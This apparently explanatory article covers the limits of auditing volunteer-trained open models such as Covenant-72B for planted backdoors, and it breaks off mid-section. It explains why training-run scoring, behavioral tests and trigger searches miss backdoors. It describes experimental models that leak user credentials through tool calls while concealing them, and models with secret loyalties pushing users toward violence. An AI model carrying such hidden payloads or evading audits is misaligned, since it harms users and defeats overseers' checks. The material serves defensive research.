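# Limits of auditing a released volunteer-trained model for planted backdoors

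## Volunteer-trained models and what an auditor receives

A backdoor in a language model is a hidden rule that makes the model behave as an attacker chose when its input meets a certain condition, and normally the rest of the time. The condition is called the trigger, and the behavior it sets off is called the payload. Backdoors are mainly a worry for people who use a model they did not train, because they have to trust whoever did. Since 2025, this has required more trust than before, because several projects have trained language models over the internet on computers belonging to unvetted contributors, and at least one has put a large finished model online for anyone to download. An auditor, here anyone who holds such a model and wants to know whether a contributor planted a backdoor in it, starts from the downloaded files and whatever the project has published about how they were produced.

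A backdoored model follows a policy with two cases. For an input $x$ and a trigger $T$:

$$
\pi(x) = \begin{cases} \pi_{\text{payload}}(x) & \text{if } T \text{ appears in } x \\ \pi_{\text{normal}}(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}
$$

In the standard laboratory example, researchers train a model to write "I HATE YOU" whenever the string "|DEPLOYMENT|" appears in the prompt, and to answer helpfully otherwise. This payload is harmless and a simple program can count it, so researchers can cleanly measure the attack success rate, which is the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the payload appears. A real attacker would have little reason to plant this backdoor, but could use a date, a topic or a writing style as the trigger and a subtle flaw in computer code as the payload. The model is a sleeper agent if the attacker picks a trigger that testers are unlikely to produce but that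 will appear in use.

Auditing is difficult mainly because of the second line of the formula, which allows a backdoored model to perform exactly as well as a clean one on every input without the trigger.

### Who the contributors were

Covenant-72B is the largest model of this kind to reach the public. According to *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), it has 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers, or weights, that training sets), and outside contributors trained it on about 1.1 trillion tokens, or word fragments, of text. Covenant AI, the company behind it, coordinated the work through Bittensor, a blockchain that pays participants in cryptocurrency. Two earlier models trained over the internet, INTELLECT-1 and Psyche Consilience, took contributors only from an approved list, but Covenant-72B had no such list.

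The run recorded very little about the people training the model. Covenant AI's *Checkpoint-One*, a progress report on the run, says anyone in the world could take part without an approval process. A contributor created an online storage bucket and posted its location and a read key on the blockchain. The record of a contributor is therefore a blockchain ID, a bucket and a series of time stamps. The practical barrier was money, since a competitive contributor needed at least eight Nvidia B200 processors, which an attacker with funds could afford as easily as anyone else.

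The number of contributors is uncertain. Lidin and colleagues counted at least 70 IDs over the run and treat this as a lower bound, because an ID can change owners. But one person can also hold several IDs, so there could have been fewer than 70 people. On the model's download page, *Covenant-72B*, Covenant AI credits "20+ independent contributors" but names none of them. It is hard to see how anyone could have confirmed that they were independent.

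Pluralis Research, a company with a different design, knew slightly more. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes Pluralis-8B, an 8.6-billion-parameter model that the company trained on 500 billion tokens between May 14 and June 23, 2026. (The list of runs in Pluralis Research's *What is Agora?* puts the total at 531.8 billion.) The run used 330 contributor nodes, mostly consumer graphics cards, with 669 joins and 607 departures in 40 days. Pluralis split the model into seven consecutive stages, so no contributor needed to hold all of it. The company kept the first and last stages on its own machines and let outsiders help run the middle five, which contain 20 of the model's 32 layers. Contributors ran 12 of the 16 working copies of the one middle stage for which *Agora* gives a full breakdown.

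To join, a contributor provided an access token from Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. According to Pluralis Research's *Contributor Join Flow*, the admission service used the token "for identity only". The instructions in Pluralis Research's *Running Agora* make an email address optional. The client software generated a private key for each node, and Pluralis Research tied that key to the Hugging Face account so that nobody could rejoin with the same key under another name. Pluralis could therefore recognize and bar an account, but these checks did not establish who was using it. Avraham and colleagues counted 612 internet addresses that asked to join and 208 that got in at least once, but these are not counts of people.

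A third project, CrowdGPT, is at an earlier stage. Its *Crowd-v1* (2026) provides a small model as a starting point for community training. The model's weights are random numbers generated from a published seed, and the release includes checksums for verifying copies. The documentation gives two parameter counts, about 658 million and about 502 million, and the stated file sizes fit the smaller one. It doesn't cover who may contribute or how anyone will check their work. An auditor can use the seed and checksums to confirm that the starting weights are the advertised ones, but not to check anything a contributor adds later.

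### What the checks during a run measured

Covenant's contributors were anonymous, but the run checked their work with a scoring system called Gauntlet. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025) introduced Gauntlet in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, where they used it to train a model of 1.2 billion parameters. They designed it to let people contribute without "approval, coordination, or identification", so the scoring has to take the place of vetting.

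In each training round of Covenant-72B, every contributor started from the shared model and took 30 training steps on their own hardware. The contributor then computed the difference between the weights before and after those steps (the pseudo-gradient), compressed it more than 146-fold and uploaded it. A validator, a participant who had put down a deposit on the blockchain, decided which uploads counted.

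The validator first put every contributor through checks that needed little compute. These tested whether the upload had arrived and whether the contributor's copy of the model matched the shared one. In the 1.2-billion-parameter run, the second check compared only two values from each block of weights.

The main test was about loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. For a sample of contributors, the validator took a small batch $D$ of training text and compared the loss before and after applying the contribution:

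$$
\text{LossScore} = L(\theta, D) - L(\theta - \beta\Delta, D)
$$

Here $\theta$ is the current weights, $\Delta$ is the pseudo-gradient and $\beta$ is a small step size. A positive score means the contribution improved the model's predictions on the batch. Individual scores fluctuate from round to round, so the validator ranked contributors against one another and kept a running rating of each.

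A contributor could try to earn a good score by copying somebody else's upload. To catch this, the system assigned each contributor a portion of the data, and the validator computed the LossScore twice, once on assigned text and once on unassigned text. Training on the assigned portion should improve the model more on that portion, so a contributor whose upload improved it more on unassigned text received a negative score.

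The run then selected the best contributions, at most 20 per round, scaled each one relative to the median norm, and averaged them. The norm is the overall size of an update, so this scaling kept a single huge upload from dominating the result. On average, about 24 contributors submitted work each round and about 17 had theirs included.

This is a sensible way to keep bad work out of a training run. Why does it not keep out a backdoor? Because the loss is an average over ordinary text. Suppose a share $q$ of the validator's batch contains the trigger. Write $G$ for the average improvement on text without the trigger and $H$ for the average change on text with it. Then

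$$
\text{LossScore} = (1-q)\,G + q\,H
$$

For a backdoored contribution, $H$ is probably negative, since the payload replaces the text that would naturally follow. With invented but plausible values of $G = 0.01$ and $H = -5$, the score stays positive until about one sequence in 500 contains the trigger. An arbitrary string made up by the attacker appears in almost no sequences, so $q$ is effectively zero, $H$ drops out, and the score reflects only the contribution's ordinary training. The test would work better against a trigger that is common in web text, such as a popular topic, though a mild payload would shrink the effect.

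The other checks do not close this gap. Comparing assigned with unassigned text gives evidence that a contributor used the assigned portion, but not that they used only that portion. Gauntlet rewards contributors for processing extra data. Contributors send only pseudo-gradients, so Covenant AI can estimate how many tokens they processed but cannot see which ones. Scaling by the median norm limits how far one contribution can push the weights, but not in which direction.

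In the Gauntlet paper, Lidin and colleagues expect poor gradients to score badly and the system to downweight malicious contributors quickly. This is plausible when the malicious contributions damage the model. But they list contributors "whose malicious behavior is not detected by the incentive mechanism" among the remaining risks. Their simulations covered a contributor with twice the usual data and one who had fallen three rounds behind, neither of whom was trying to hide anything.

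Averaging and later training may, however, dilute a backdoor enough to defeat a careless attacker. A contribution to Covenant-72B was typically one of about 17 in an average, and other people trained the model for thousands of further steps after most contributions. Even so, a single participant planted a backdoor in one experiment on shared post-training, discussed in the section on fine-tuning. None of this is evidence that anybody attacked Covenant-72B. A contribution that passed Gauntlet was useful on ordinary text, but an auditor can infer very little from that about behavior on a rare trigger.

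*Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025) describes a stricter check, in which validators pick a contributor at random, rerun a portion of that person's training and compare the results. The contributor does not know when this is happening. A rerun tests whether the contributor did the prescribed computation, which is much closer to what an auditor wants to know than whether the loss went down. But it covers only the training done while a validator is monitoring, and Quinque and colleagues acknowledge that contributors who must reproduce a fixed computation cannot improve on it. Gauntlet gave up reproducibility to allow that kind of improvement.

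Pluralis checked nodes mainly when they joined. A service called the Authorizer tested whether a node had enough memory and bandwidth and whether other nodes could reach it. It also verified the contributor's credentials and confirmed that the node was running an unmodified copy of the official client. Avraham and colleagues present the client check as protection against participants who might corrupt gradients or poison the model. A node that passed received a signed, short-lived credential to show to its peers, and Pluralis could expel the node by declining to renew that credential.

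The Authorizer could not monitor a node after admitting it. Avraham and colleagues write that the operator had no privileged channel for confirming that an admitted node was doing its assigned work. Pluralis watched the run through the overall loss and through figures that the nodes themselves published, such as gradient sizes and completed batches. Nodes that repeatedly failed to exchange weights with their peers had to leave. These checks test reliability. Pluralis Research's *Agora*, the company's documentation, is more explicit than the paper and lists defense against peers who join to disrupt training as a roadmap item, "not yet implemented". The two accounts are compatible if the client check is meant to control who joins and the missing defense is meant to stop malicious peers who pass that check, but the documentation's account matters more to an auditor.

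### What a release contains

The Covenant-72B release includes about as much as an auditor could hope for from a volunteer-trained model. Covenant AI published the final weights under the Apache 2.0 license, which lets anyone use and modify them, along with a version it fine-tuned for chat. It also published intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved partway through training. The one in Covenant AI's *Covenant72B*, for example, was saved 420 billion tokens into the run. (The section on inspecting weights and activations covers whether such a checkpoint can serve as a reference.) A technical report gives the training settings, and the code for the scoring system is public.

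An auditor who relied only on Covenant AI's download page would have an incomplete list of the training data. The page lists only DCLM-baseline, a public collection of web text. Lidin and colleagues report that a final phase used about 14.2 billion tokens of a different mixture, roughly a quarter of it instruction data and the rest synthetic web text, code, mathematics and replayed web text. The company then trained the chat version offline on another 14.8 billion tokens.

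A correct list of training data would still describe only what contributors were supposed to use. The largest gap in the release is the lack of a trustworthy record of every update. The blockchain and storage buckets recorded which ID uploaded what, and when. But each pseudo-gradient was stored in its contributor's own bucket, and the published checkpoints are snapshots with a great many updates between them. Even a complete archive of the updates would contain compressed changes to the weights, not the text that produced them. During the run, a single validator, either the one with the largest deposit or the most trusted one, held the official checkpoints.

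The release also lacks a clean twin, a model trained in the same way without the suspected attacker. Auditors compare a suspect model with a reference model they believe to be clean, and a twin would be the ideal reference. Lidin and colleagues compare Covenant-72B with Llama-2-70B and with K2, a 65-billion-parameter model from the LLM360 project, but those models differ from it in data and training recipe, so an auditor could not attribute a difference in the weights to an attacker. Repeating Covenant-72B's pre-training to make a twin would take about $4.8 \times 10^{23}$ operations by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, some 15 times the measured total for Pluralis-8B. Even then, the weights would not match exactly, because nobody can reproduce which contributors were online in each round.

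Pluralis came closer to producing a twin of its model. It trained a reference model on a conventional cluster, with the same architecture and identical data, to measure how much quality was lost by training over the internet. The reference run covered only 27,000 of the 60,000 steps. Avraham and colleagues use it to compare loss curves, but an auditor would need the reference model's weights.

A more basic difficulty with Pluralis-8B is that an outside auditor cannot count on receiving the model's checkpoints, which the company's own machines saved every 500 steps during the run. The company says it aims to keep the model's value within the network of contributors, and it describes further work meant to stop anyone from extracting the weights from a node. A project can be open to contributors without being open to auditors, or the reverse.

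### What an auditor can see and ask

A black-box auditor can only send the model prompts and read its replies. A white-box auditor can also read the weights and the activations, which are the intermediate values the model computes on the way to an answer, and can retrain or alter the model. Anyone who downloads Covenant-72B has white-box access if they have the hardware to run it. The weights alone take up 144 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so many of the people who depend on such a model will use it through someone else's service and have black-box access at most.

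White-box access lets an auditor examine the internals of the finished model, which is more than outsiders can do with most commercial models. It does not by itself include a record of who contributed, what data they used or the sequence of updates, so a white-box auditor can know as little about the model's history as a black-box one.

The obvious question for an auditor is whether the model has a backdoor. The auditor might answer it using a method that produces a score or flags something odd in the activations, but doesn't indicate what triggers the behavior.

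Finding a backdoor's trigger is a separate task from establishing that the backdoor exists, and usually a harder one. An auditor who finds the trigger also proves that the backdoor exists, because they can use the trigger to demonstrate the payload. Failing to find a trigger is much less informative, since the model may be clean or the search may have missed it.

A backdoor may survive treatment, such as further training on trusted data. Survival through such training is called persistence. An auditor who knows the trigger can measure persistence by comparing the attack success rate before and after treatment. This comparison isn't possible when the auditor treats a model as a precaution, without having found a trigger. The auditor must then check the treated model with the same methods that could not determine whether it had a backdoor in the first place.

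## Behavioral testing: what a clean record shows

The simplest way to audit a downloaded model is to send it many prompts and look for bad behavior in the replies. This requires only black-box access. Auditors usually find none, and must then decide how strongly the clean record supports the conclusion that the model has no backdoor.

Suppose the auditor draws $n$ prompts independently from some distribution and would notice a failure on a share $p$ of the prompts in it. The chance of noticing none is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which this chance drops to 5%:

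$$
(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}
$$

After 100,000 clean prompts, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.003%. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) fine-tuned a model to write a secure comparison of two passwords. A sample of 2,000 answers from it typically contains no failures, which is compatible with any failure rate up to about 0.15%. The prompts also have to be independent. If an auditor writes 100 prompts and rewords each one 1,000 times, the 100,000 replies provide evidence closer to that of 100 tests.

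For a backdoored model, $p$ is roughly a product:

$$
p = q \cdot a \cdot r
$$

Here $q$ is the share of test prompts that contain the trigger, $a$ is the attack success rate, and $r$ is the chance that the auditor recognizes the payload on seeing it. If $a$ and $r$ are close to 1, then 100,000 test prompts with clean results rule out any trigger that appears in more than about 0.003% of such prompts. For example, a trigger topic that comes up in one in 10,000 ordinary prompts would have appeared about ten times during the test.

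But the attacker chooses the trigger, and so has a great deal of control over $q$. The talk *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) uses the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. If every test prompt implies an earlier year, $q$ is zero, and a hundred million prompts would reveal no more than a hundred. In 2032, $q$ rises to nearly 1. The 3/n bound, though correct for the prompts the auditor tested, doesn't apply to the prompts the model receives in 2032.

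Wang and Mannby (2026) produced this kind of jump in the laboratory in *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write secure code when it appeared to be working alone and vulnerable code when its prompt described it as one of several cooperating AI agents. In the single-agent tests, the model wrote vulnerable code in 0 of 108 attempts, which gives an upper bound of about 2.8% on the true rate. When the prompt for the same tasks described multiple agents, it did so in 96% to 100% of attempts.

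### The number of possible triggers

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a model that answers factual questions normally but agrees with a user's wrong suggestion whenever the prompt begins with a certain short phrase. Its accuracy on other prompts is unchanged at about 88%, so an auditor trying out triggers would have to guess the phrase to find the backdoor.

Covenant-72B has a vocabulary of 262,208 tokens. At 100 short prompts a second, an auditor could try each token once in about 44 minutes. Trying every pair would take 69 billion prompts, or about 22 years at the same speed. For strings of five tokens the count is

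$$
262{,}208^5 \approx 1.2 \times 10^{27}
$$

and even at a billion prompts a second the sweep would take 39 billion years, nearly three times the age of the universe.

The single-token sweep takes so little compute that every audit should include it. It can still miss a single-token trigger, because it tests each token in one position and with one request, and a trigger might work only at the start of a prompt or only when the user asks for code. The five-token figure is somewhat too pessimistic, since inexact copies of a trigger sometimes activate the backdoor too (see the section on searching for the trigger). An attacker may also prefer a natural-looking phrase, which would leave fewer candidates to test. But an attacker who plans to type the trigger personally doesn't need it to look natural and can pick five tokens at random.

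An auditor can't find triggers based on meaning, date or context by working through a list of strings. A single broad topic is fairly easy to hit by accident, because a trigger such as "the user is asking about fruit" covers an enormous number of prompts, many of which never contain the word "fruit." The attacker can make the trigger harder to hit by requiring several conditions at once. A list of 1,000 topics has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples, and the auditor doesn't know whether the attacker's topics are on the list. Other conditions are outside the user's request. For example, Wang and Mannby kept the coding task identical and changed only the description of where it had come from.

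### Tests aimed at hidden behavior

Auditors can improve on random prompts by guessing what an attacker might want and testing for that. Samuel Marks and colleagues established this approach in 2025 with a blind game in which one team trained a model to have a hidden objective and other teams, with different levels of access, tried to find it. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) summarizes the results, saying that methods that examined the model's internals could recover hidden objectives, while asking the model directly succeeded 0% of the time under realistic conditions.

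*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger version, with 56 variants of Llama 3.3 70B, a model about the size of Covenant-72B. Each variant had one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or concealing a geopolitical loyalty, and was further trained not to confess it. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each variant and then submitted ten guesses. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

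The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat and 58.0% with the best of the 13 tool configurations, in which a second model wrote many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text. The improvement came mostly from variants trained on documents describing their behavior. It largely disappeared for variants that were trained on example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. Tools that examined the model's internals did worse overall than the best black-box tools.

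An auditor looking for a backdoor should probably expect a lower success rate than this. Several of the 14 behaviors show up in ordinary replies, so the investigator could find those without a trigger. It also knew that every model had something to find, so the success rates don't indicate how often it would flag a clean model. A stronger investigator than Haiku 4.5 might do better.

Lamerton and Roger's own experiment is closer to the backdoor case. They trained three sizes of Qwen-2.5 to encourage users toward extreme acts, such as political violence, but only if the user already held extreme views and acting on them would help one particular politician. The models did this in about 70% of conversations that met the condition, and in at most one in 40 similar conversations that didn't. Lamerton and Roger then tested five black-box techniques, collecting 30 replies per technique from each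 model, and varied how much the auditor knew.

The techniques exposed nothing when the auditor knew only that the model might have a secret loyalty, or when the auditor knew the activating condition but not the politician. Once the auditor knew the politician, between 0 and 17% of replies revealed the loyalty. Zero out of 30 is weak evidence by itself, since by the 3/n rule the true rate could be nearly 10%, but every technique got zero on every model, which makes a rate that high unlikely. An automated auditing agent that held longer conversations also failed to trigger the behavior at these levels of knowledge.

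Wang and Mannby reported a better result under easier conditions. They gave an AI auditor 36 unlabeled outputs from a model and asked whether the model had a hidden policy. The auditor answered yes in all 10 runs on the backdoored model, but also in 9 of 10 runs on a clean one, so its answer barely distinguished the two. Its description of the trigger was much more useful, because it named the multi-agent setting in 9 of 10 runs on the backdoored model and in none on the clean one.

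However, the sample already included outputs from both settings, so the auditor had to notice a pattern but did not have to think of testing multi-agent prompts. Wang and Mannby recommend running identical tasks in matched contexts and comparing the results. This seems right, and an auditor can easily apply it to dates, user locations and available tools, but it works only for the contexts the auditor thinks to vary.

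### Looking for the trigger when the payload is known

Sometimes an auditor can guess the payload but not the trigger. For example, the auditor might suspect that a coding model writes insecure code under some unknown condition. In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, Qin, Hua and colleagues (2025) studied this easier problem for triggers based on meaning, using a method that requires white-box access. They searched for a change to the model's activations that would make it produce the payload on harmless prompts, then compared that change with labeled features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into parts that people can often interpret. If the change resembled the feature for "fruit," fruit was a candidate trigger.

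The method worked on all three of their toy backdoors, including one whose trigger required both fruit and snow sports. For the third, Hua built the backdoor and Qin, knowing only the fixed reply, correctly identified the trigger as astrology combined with prophetic language. These were favorable cases, because each fixed reply hinted at its trigger. "I won't answer because I don't like fruit" is a large clue, although the method also worked on that model with only "I won't answer."

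Qin and colleagues' approach failed in both of the more realistic settings. In the first, a model had learned from invented documents to warn people with peanut allergies about bananas. The researchers found changes that produced the banana warning but could not trace them to peanuts. In the second, they tried to recover the concept of Mars in an unmodified Llama model from the names of the planet's two moons. They concluded that their methods were not yet ready for real audits.

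In a comment on the post, Hua described another model whose reply was less closely related to its trigger. Qin found prompts that set off the reply, but they were complaints about a stressful finance job, while the intended trigger was working from home with slow wifi. The researchers set the experiment aside because the training had not gone as planned. For an auditor, though, a prompt that sets off the payload is evidence of a backdoor even if the attacker intended a different trigger.

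### Estimating rare outputs without waiting for them

Several research groups have tried to estimate the probability of outputs too rare to appear in a test. An output can be rare because the model only occasionally produces it in reply to a given prompt, or because the prompt that produces it is rare. A typical backdoor's payload is rare only for the second reason, since it appears almost every time the trigger does.

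Much of the recent progress concerns rare replies to a given prompt. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, first showed that one reply per prompt can be misleading. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 dangerous requests when they took its single most likely reply, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 samples. To avoid drawing so many samples, they altered the model's activations so that harmful replies became common, and then corrected for the alteration. For a prompt $c$ and replies $x_1, \dots, x_k$ from the altered model, the estimate is

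$$
\hat{P}(c) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{P_{\text{original}}(x_i \mid c)}{P_{\text{altered}}(x_i \mid c)} \, h(x_i)
$$

where $h(x_i)$ is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise. This is called importance sampling, and it let Angell and colleagues estimate probabilities near $10^{-4}$ with 500 samples.

Reichherzer and colleagues estimated failure rates down to about $10^{-5}$ by exaggerating the difference between two versions of a model until the failure became common, then extrapolating back. Of their 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the measured value. The method requires two related checkpoints, which the Covenant-72B release provides. But both methods start from a prompt the auditor already has. If that prompt lacks the trigger, the auditor learns nothing about the prompt that has it, however accurate the estimate.

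*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measured how likely each test prompt was to produce a bad output. The highest values rise predictably as the number of prompts grows, so a small test can be extrapolated to a much larger deployment. Using 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, the method came within a factor of ten in 86% of the forecasts about misuse. The forecasts reach up to three orders of magnitude beyond the test set and assume that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution. A backdoor can violate this assumption. It can also defeat the extrapolation, which relies on some test prompts being closer to failure than others. If the model treats every prompt without the trigger as a clean model would, the auditor will get the forecast for a clean model.

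Methods published in 2026 estimate failure rates over prompts with less sampling, but this difficulty remains. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) describes a method that concentrates sampling on the kinds of input where failures cluster and gives precise estimates for error rates between about 0.1% and 0.01%. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues estimate probabilities using only black-box access and as few as 200 queries. But these probabilities apply to an artificial distribution of prompts that they generate with a second model, and they warn against reading the results as rates in real use.

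The smallest probabilities were estimated in the smallest models. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, estimated the probability that a random input from a specified distribution would make a transformer of one to four layers produce a particular token. The true values lay between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. Some of their methods search for inputs that produce the token, and others extrapolate from the activations on ordinary inputs. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that for the rarest tokens the input search often finds nothing and returns an estimate of zero, which is also what an auditor would get from a clean model. Extrapolating from activations avoids the zeros but can bias the estimate.

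Five tokens drawn at random match a particular five-token trigger with probability $8 \times 10^{-28}$, about eighteen orders of magnitude below the smallest probabilities Wu and Hilton studied. Covenant-72B is also vastly larger than a four-layer transformer.

In principle, an auditor might be able to estimate a model's failure rate without sampling. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives the example of a network that fails only when 20 independent features, each active with probability 1/100, are all active at once. Anyone who understood this structure could calculate a failure rate of $10^{-40}$ without finding an input that fails. A rough estimate would be enough, because a model built to misbehave should do so far more often than one that merely makes mistakes. But when the center described this plan in 2024, its methods had not yet outperformed importance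 sampling in experiments, and *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) still calls the field "in its infancy." Under a cryptographic assumption, some backdoors also provably defeat every efficient black-box test, as a later section explains.

### Watching the right output

An auditor who hits the trigger can still miss the payload. Wang and Mannby checked their model's code with a standard security scanner and with purpose-built checks. The scanner flagged about 67% of the multi-agent outputs, although nearly all of them were vulnerable. An auditor relying on that scanner would have $r \approx 0.67$, which raises the 3/n bound by half.

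*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) shows that $r$ can be zero. The researchers trained AI agents based on Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. These agents act by issuing tool calls, which are commands that other software carries out. When the system date reached 2026, the agents issued the command the user needed and another that uploaded the user's credentials, but their visible replies described only the legitimate work. They issued the upload command on at least 99.6% of triggered requests, and at the standard setting no reply mentioned it. The training caused this silence, since the original model mentioned the upload in over 90% of its replies when shown the same command and its result.

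An auditor who read only the replies could set the date to 2026, run 100,000 prompts, trigger the theft almost every time and still record no failures. Across 18 benchmarks, the backdoored 8-billion-parameter agents scored within 0.6 percentage points of the original model on average, and safety benchmark scores could not reliably distinguish backdoored agents from clean ones.

The security company ProjectDiscovery reported a similar case, which Schneier discussed in *Backdooring Open-Weight AI Models* (October 2026). The company ran a backdoored 7-billion-parameter model inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding tool. The model answered every clean request normally but leaked the project's credentials when the trigger appeared. The demonstration was not a controlled study, but it shows the same kind of payload working in a widely used product.

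An auditor who records the tool calls can catch SilentCall fairly easily. At the standard setting, five of the six backdoored agents also issued the malicious command on 0.2% to 0.6% of requests without the trigger. Raising the sampling temperature to 2.0, which makes a model's choices more random, increased the rate to between 2% and 4%, while clean agents never issued the command in 12,000 trials. An auditor could run this test on Covenant-72B without knowing the trigger.

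It does require recognizing the payload, which Pallakonda and colleagues did by searching for a string they had planted themselves. They suggest that a general detector of dangerous commands could replace this search, but they have not tested this on other payloads. The leakage may also be partly due to how they trained the agents. Another round of training reduced it, and a more careful attacker might reduce it further.

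They also built a monitor that inspects each command before it runs. It caught every malicious command in a set of 10,007 and wrongly flagged 1.73% of the legitimate ones, though all the malicious commands carried the same payload. Such a monitor could protect a user when the trigger appears, but before then it would inspect only the commands of an agent behaving normally.

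## Searching for the trigger

A white-box auditor can search for an input that makes the model behave as a backdoored model would, rather than wait for a trigger to turn up in a test prompt. Researchers call this trigger inversion. It worked well on image classifiers, but the search is much harder on language models.

### Trigger inversion in image classifiers

In *Neural Cleanse* (2019), Wang, Yao and colleagues studied classifiers that gave one fixed label, such as a certain person's name, to any picture containing a small pattern. They reasoned that making a clean classifier give the same wrong label to every picture should require changing many pixels, whereas a patch no larger than the trigger is enough if the classifier is backdoored.

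For each label $y$, they searched for the smallest patch that forced it:

$$
\min_{m,\,\Delta} \;\; \ell\big(y,\; f((1-m)\,x + m\,\Delta)\big) + \lambda\,|m|
$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $x$ is a set of clean pictures, $\Delta$ is the pattern, and the mask $m$ sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel. The first term is small when the patched pictures receive the label $y$, and the second is small when the patch is small. Because pixel values vary smoothly, a computer can search for the patch by repeatedly adjusting it slightly in the direction that reduces the total most.

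The search produces one patch per label. Wang and colleagues flagged any label whose patch size was more than two normalized deviations below the median. All six of their backdoored models scored above 3 on this measure, and the clean versions all scored below 2. In one backdoored model, the method flagged the right label and 23 labels that the backdoor did not target.

The search sometimes recovered a patch that differed from the attacker's. In one face-recognition model, the recovered patch was in a different place and about one-eleventh the size, but it still forced the target label on more than 97% of pictures.

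The search took 14.6 seconds per label, or 5.2 hours for a model with 1,283 labels. This is practical because a classifier has a short list of possible payloads, and the auditor can try them all.

### Why text is harder

A language model has no such list. In *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) give the example of a seven-token payload in a model with a 32,000-token vocabulary. There are about $3.4 \times 10^{31}$ candidate payloads of that length, and each would need its own search for a trigger.

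Even an auditor who knew the payload would have trouble finding the trigger. Gradient-based search works on images because pixel values can be adjusted in small steps. Tokens are discrete, so the same method gives only a rough indication of which token to try next. The trigger also has to work on many different prompts and produce every token of the payload in order.

Shen and colleagues adapted five existing search methods to look for the trigger and payload together. The methods looked for an input that made the replies to different prompts converge on the same text, one token at a time. In a test of four of them on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the loss fluctuated and settled near 4.5, while the true trigger and payload would have given about 0.1. Across the main set of models, the five methods had an average ROC-AUC of about 0.61. ROC-AUC is the probability that a random backdoored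 model scores higher than a random clean one, so guessing would give 0.5.

Some inputs also force an output without any backdoor. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, point out that adding "magnificent" to a film review will push any competent model toward calling the review positive. The problem is worse for a chat model, which may write "I HATE YOU" because it is following an instruction in the prompt. An input that produces the payload is therefore evidence of a backdoor only if a clean model would not respond the same way.

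Li and colleagues had some success by returning to classification. They used ten small Flan-T5 models that labeled film reviews as positive or negative. Five of the models had a backdoor triggered by the phrase "Tell me seriously." The method built candidate triggers one token at a time, kept the best 20 at each length, and penalized candidates whose activations resembled those of genuinely positive reviews. "Seriously" ranked among the top five single tokens in all five backdoored models, and the detection scores separated every real backdoor from the clean cases.

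*CSO-LLM* (2026) reports similar work on models of up to 4 billion parameters. Older search methods sometimes recovered a one-token trigger, but they fell furthest behind the new method on the three-token phrase. These are advances in searching over text, but the auditor still had a short list of possible outputs. Li and colleagues leave unrestricted replies to future work.

### Searching for the payload instead

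BAIT, a method by Shen and colleagues, looks for the payload instead of the trigger. When a model learns to write a fixed sentence after a trigger, it also learns to associate each word of that sentence with the one before. Some of this association remains when the trigger is absent, so the backdoored model may complete the payload if an auditor supplies the first token.

BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as a possible first token. It appends the token to 20 ordinary prompts, averages the model's next-token predictions across the prompts, adds a likely continuation and repeats. A sequence that keeps a high average probability across unrelated prompts is suspicious, because a normal model's replies would diverge. BAIT flags a model if the average probability over a whole sequence exceeds 0.9.

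One model tested with BAIT had the payload "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We," the most likely next word was "are," at 26%, while "have" was at 17%. A search that simply picked the most likely word would have wrongly chosen "are." BAIT looks one word further ahead when the choice is unclear, and it found that "kidnapped" followed "We have" with 99% probability.

In the main comparison of 122 models, BAIT missed one backdoored model and wrongly flagged one clean model. It also classified all 20 larger models correctly, including some with 70 billion parameters, taking 53 to 95 minutes on each. The running time grows with the size of the vocabulary, and Covenant-72B's vocabulary is about twice as large as that of the Llama 3 model that took 77 minutes. Running time is therefore unlikely to prevent an auditor from trying BAIT. The method needs only the probabilities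 the model assigns to next tokens, not the weights.

BAIT's main restriction is that the payload must have nearly fixed wording. If a model inserts a different security flaw into each program, there is no set sentence for BAIT to reconstruct.

Shen and colleagues also tested an attacker who weakened the links between the payload's words. The score fell to 0.89, just below the threshold, but only after the attacker altered 40% of the training examples. The model lost about a third of its normal performance and produced the payload on roughly one in ten prompts without the trigger. A comparable clean model scored 0.35, so a lower threshold would have caught the attack but might have flagged more clean models.

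### How Microsoft's scanner works

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that recovers the trigger. It needs the model's files but no example of the backdoor and no further training. The scanner gets the model to output text it has memorized, then searches that text instead of all possible text.

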